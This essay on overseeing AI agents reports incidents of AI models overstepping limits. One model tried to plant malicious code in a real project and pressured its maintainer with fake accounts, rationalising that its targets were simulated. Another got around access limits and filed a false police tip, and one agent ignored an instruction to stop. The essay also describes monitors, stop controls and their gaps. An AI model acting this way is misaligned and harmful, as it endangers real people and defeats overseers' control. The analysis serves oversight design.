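Two agents could each get 99% of their tasks right, even if one makes only small arithmetic mistakes and the other publishes patients' records once in 100,000 tasks. An ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish them. If an agent completes *n* tasks without a serious failure, its rate of serious failures could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 such tasks, that limit is 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 serious failures a year for an organisation that runs a million tasks annually.

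This limit also holds only if future tasks resemble past ones. If an agent behaves differently when it believes that nobody is watching or that its surroundings aren't real, a clean record in one setting is poor evidence of how it will behave in another.

One example is a July 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.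 No real-world harm resulted.

The failure occurred in nine of 43 runs, so it was not rare. But people probably could not have predicted it from the model's record on everyday tasks, because few of those tasks combine an instruction to attack something with open access to the internet.

These failures also involved the model's reasoning, unlike slips such as a miscopied number. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

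Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some involving US government websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around limits on what it could access. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

Such an action can go unnoticed for weeks. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. On July 18, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip ended up as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

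### Would approval, monitoring or restricted access have helped?

Someone asked to approve the false tip would probably have refused if the prompt had made clear that the form went to a police website. But that prompt might have come after hundreds of harmless ones, and people tend to stop reading by then. Someone who checked the logs the next day could not have prevented the submission, but could have told the police almost twelve weeks earlier. Giving the model saved copies of webpages, or blocking it from submitting forms, would have prevented the tip without anyone watching. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

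Approving each action would have been harder in AISI's test. Commands in a hacking exercise are supposed to look like attacks, so the approver would have had to notice which targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could also make a model's reasoning more difficult to monitor. A monitor that checked where each connection led would not depend on the model's reasons. The model could not have reached the software project without internet access, which AISI no longer enables by default in its cyber tests.

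Restrictions can fail too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. A person approving its commands might well have believed the instructions and approved the attacks.

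Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth because it had overlooked some tests with internet access, which it discovered only while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Claude found no other incident as serious. At a minute each, one person would need about 4,000 working years to read all 481 million.

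People are worst at noticing what they rarely see, so having them approve every step is a poor way to catch rare failures. It is more useful for them to decide what an agent can access and what the monitors should look for. Outside scrutiny can also help, if only because it requires a company to gather its records for someone else.

### Stopping an agent without approving its steps

Requiring approval delays every action, including harmless ones, while a stop control causes delay only when someone uses it. A person or another system still has to monitor the work so that it can be stopped when necessary.

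OpenAI's *Control Room* describes such a control for the company's research systems. It can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report from November 2026, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, the software that runs the model checks whether a job still has permission whenever the job requests more output from its model. After a stop order, the software rejects the next request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of recent permissions, which takes time to update.

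If Control Room fails, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses requests by default. This doesn't require the agent to cooperate, unlike a user's instruction to stop, which one agent ignored as it kept deleting messages. But an agent that runs one command a second could still run 35 more before it stops, and stopping it does not undo them.

The total time in which an agent can do harm has three parts:

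exposure = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

If nobody reads an alert for an hour, cutting the stopping time from 35 seconds to zero shortens the exposure by only about 1%. In the Philadelphia case, a faster stop would have made no difference, because nobody noticed in time. The decision to stop can also fail. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an earlier alert at OpenAI that did not lead to the expected stop.

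Companies therefore let software make some of these decisions. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's monitoring models can raise an alert or pause a job, depending on the risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check for attempts to escape a test environment. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Someone must have the authority to stop an agent at short notice, even if software can also stop it, because monitors detect only the problems they were designed to detect. For example, a hospital might need to stop an agent after a patient complaint or a court order, even though the agent is working as intended. The person with this authority doesn't need to read the agent's work all day.

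A badly timed stop can also do damage, for example by leaving patient records split between an old database and a new one. Article 14 therefore requires a high-risk system to be able to halt "in a safe state". The hospital would have to plan for that before it needed to stop the system.

### Skills that people stop using

Colonoscopy provides some of the best evidence on whether professionals lose skill after working with AI. A doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such a system.

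Before they began using AI, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopy patients. Afterwards, in the colonoscopies they still did without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Something other than lost skill may have caused the fall, because the study compared two periods rather than randomly exposing some doctors to AI. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is below the original rate, though this could be due to chance. Since this kind of AI has usually increased detection in trials, a change in workload or patients is a serious possibility.

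The doctors were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI, so if they did lose skill, occasional practice may not be enough to prevent it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, researchers working with Anthropic, tested whether AI also makes it harder to acquire a skill. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks using a Python library they didn't know, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

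The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill programmers would need to check an AI's code. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than those who let it do most of the work, although the better programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment covered a single session with a chat assistant, so it doesn't show how much people would learn over months of working with agents.

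Losing a skill does harm only if someone still needs it, and the statistician needs hers for as long as she has to judge the agent's work. In the earlier example, she caught 60% of unsound experiment designs, so reviewing them was worthwhile if at least 9% were unsound. If she fell out of practice and caught only 30%, at least 18% would have to be unsound for her reviews to be worthwhile. The hospital could then correctly conclude that her reviews were a waste of time, but only because its own way of working had let her skill decline.

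She could protect her skill by doing one analysis a week herself and comparing it with the agent's. This would take some of her time but would not delay the project, because the agent would not have to wait for her. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that one analysis a week would be enough, so the hospital should also test her regularly with planted errors.

### When understanding is the purpose

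In some work, people want to understand the answer as well as have it. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems but object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

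Mathematicians traditionally spend years discussing and simplifying a new proof, until a student can learn it from a textbook. They also give students problems chosen to develop their skills. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of answers from AI will disrupt both, and that ideas from AI will never become part of mathematics unless people are willing to develop them. They don't oppose AI in general, and think it could improve and speed up genuine study.

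In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objects that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood, and that some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. He considers understanding partly a luxury and thinks a machine-checked result is useful even without it. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but thinks the medallists should have examined their own institutions, which have long rewarded people for publishing more papers. He also questions why AI should become so good at proving theorems yet stay weak at the rest of mathematics.

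Nguyen's argument is strongest when people only need to know that a result is true. An engineer can rely on a theorem without following its proof, just as a hospital can use a drug before anyone knows how it works. The argument is weaker when people need to know why a result is true before they can take the next step, for example to judge whether a method will work on a different problem.

Even if the medallists are right, people can understand a proof without having to approve it before its release. Rubinstein's AI-assisted guide to the Riemann proof appeared after Lean had checked the proof, which mathematicians can go on studying for as long as they like. The declaration better supports giving people time, credit and jobs for explaining results than requiring their approval before release. It also supports slower announcements, because the medallists complain that rushed ones leave no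 time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work.

### The harm done by waiting

Making a capable system wait can also harm people. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a system that warned staff at five US hospitals of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A clinician had to confirm each alert. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics, the death rate in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

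Staff may have responded fastest to the patients they could most easily help, so the delay itself may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that how quickly a person responds can matter as much as whether she makes the right decision. It doesn't mean that TREWS should have ordered antibiotics by itself, because some of its alerts were false. A hospital could keep a person involved and shorten the wait by having enough staff to answer alerts.

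The same applies to research results that affect patients. Suppose the follow-up calls prevent one readmission for every 50 patients, and the hospital discharges 250 patients a week. If the result waits two days for approval, about 70 patients miss a call and one or two return to hospital unnecessarily. If a committee takes six months, there are about 130 unnecessary readmissions. The statistician's knowledge of the 2023 recording change may justify the two-day wait. To justify six months, the committee would have to prevent a much greater harm. Alternatively, the hospital could start the calls on a few wards while the committee decides.

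Those 130 patients would never know that a delay had caused their readmission, and nobody would blame the committee. But if the committee approved a faulty analysis, its members could be blamed. A reviewer who can be blamed only for what she approves has a good reason to delay. The hospital could correct this by recording how long each decision took and what harm the delay caused, along with the errors the committee missed.
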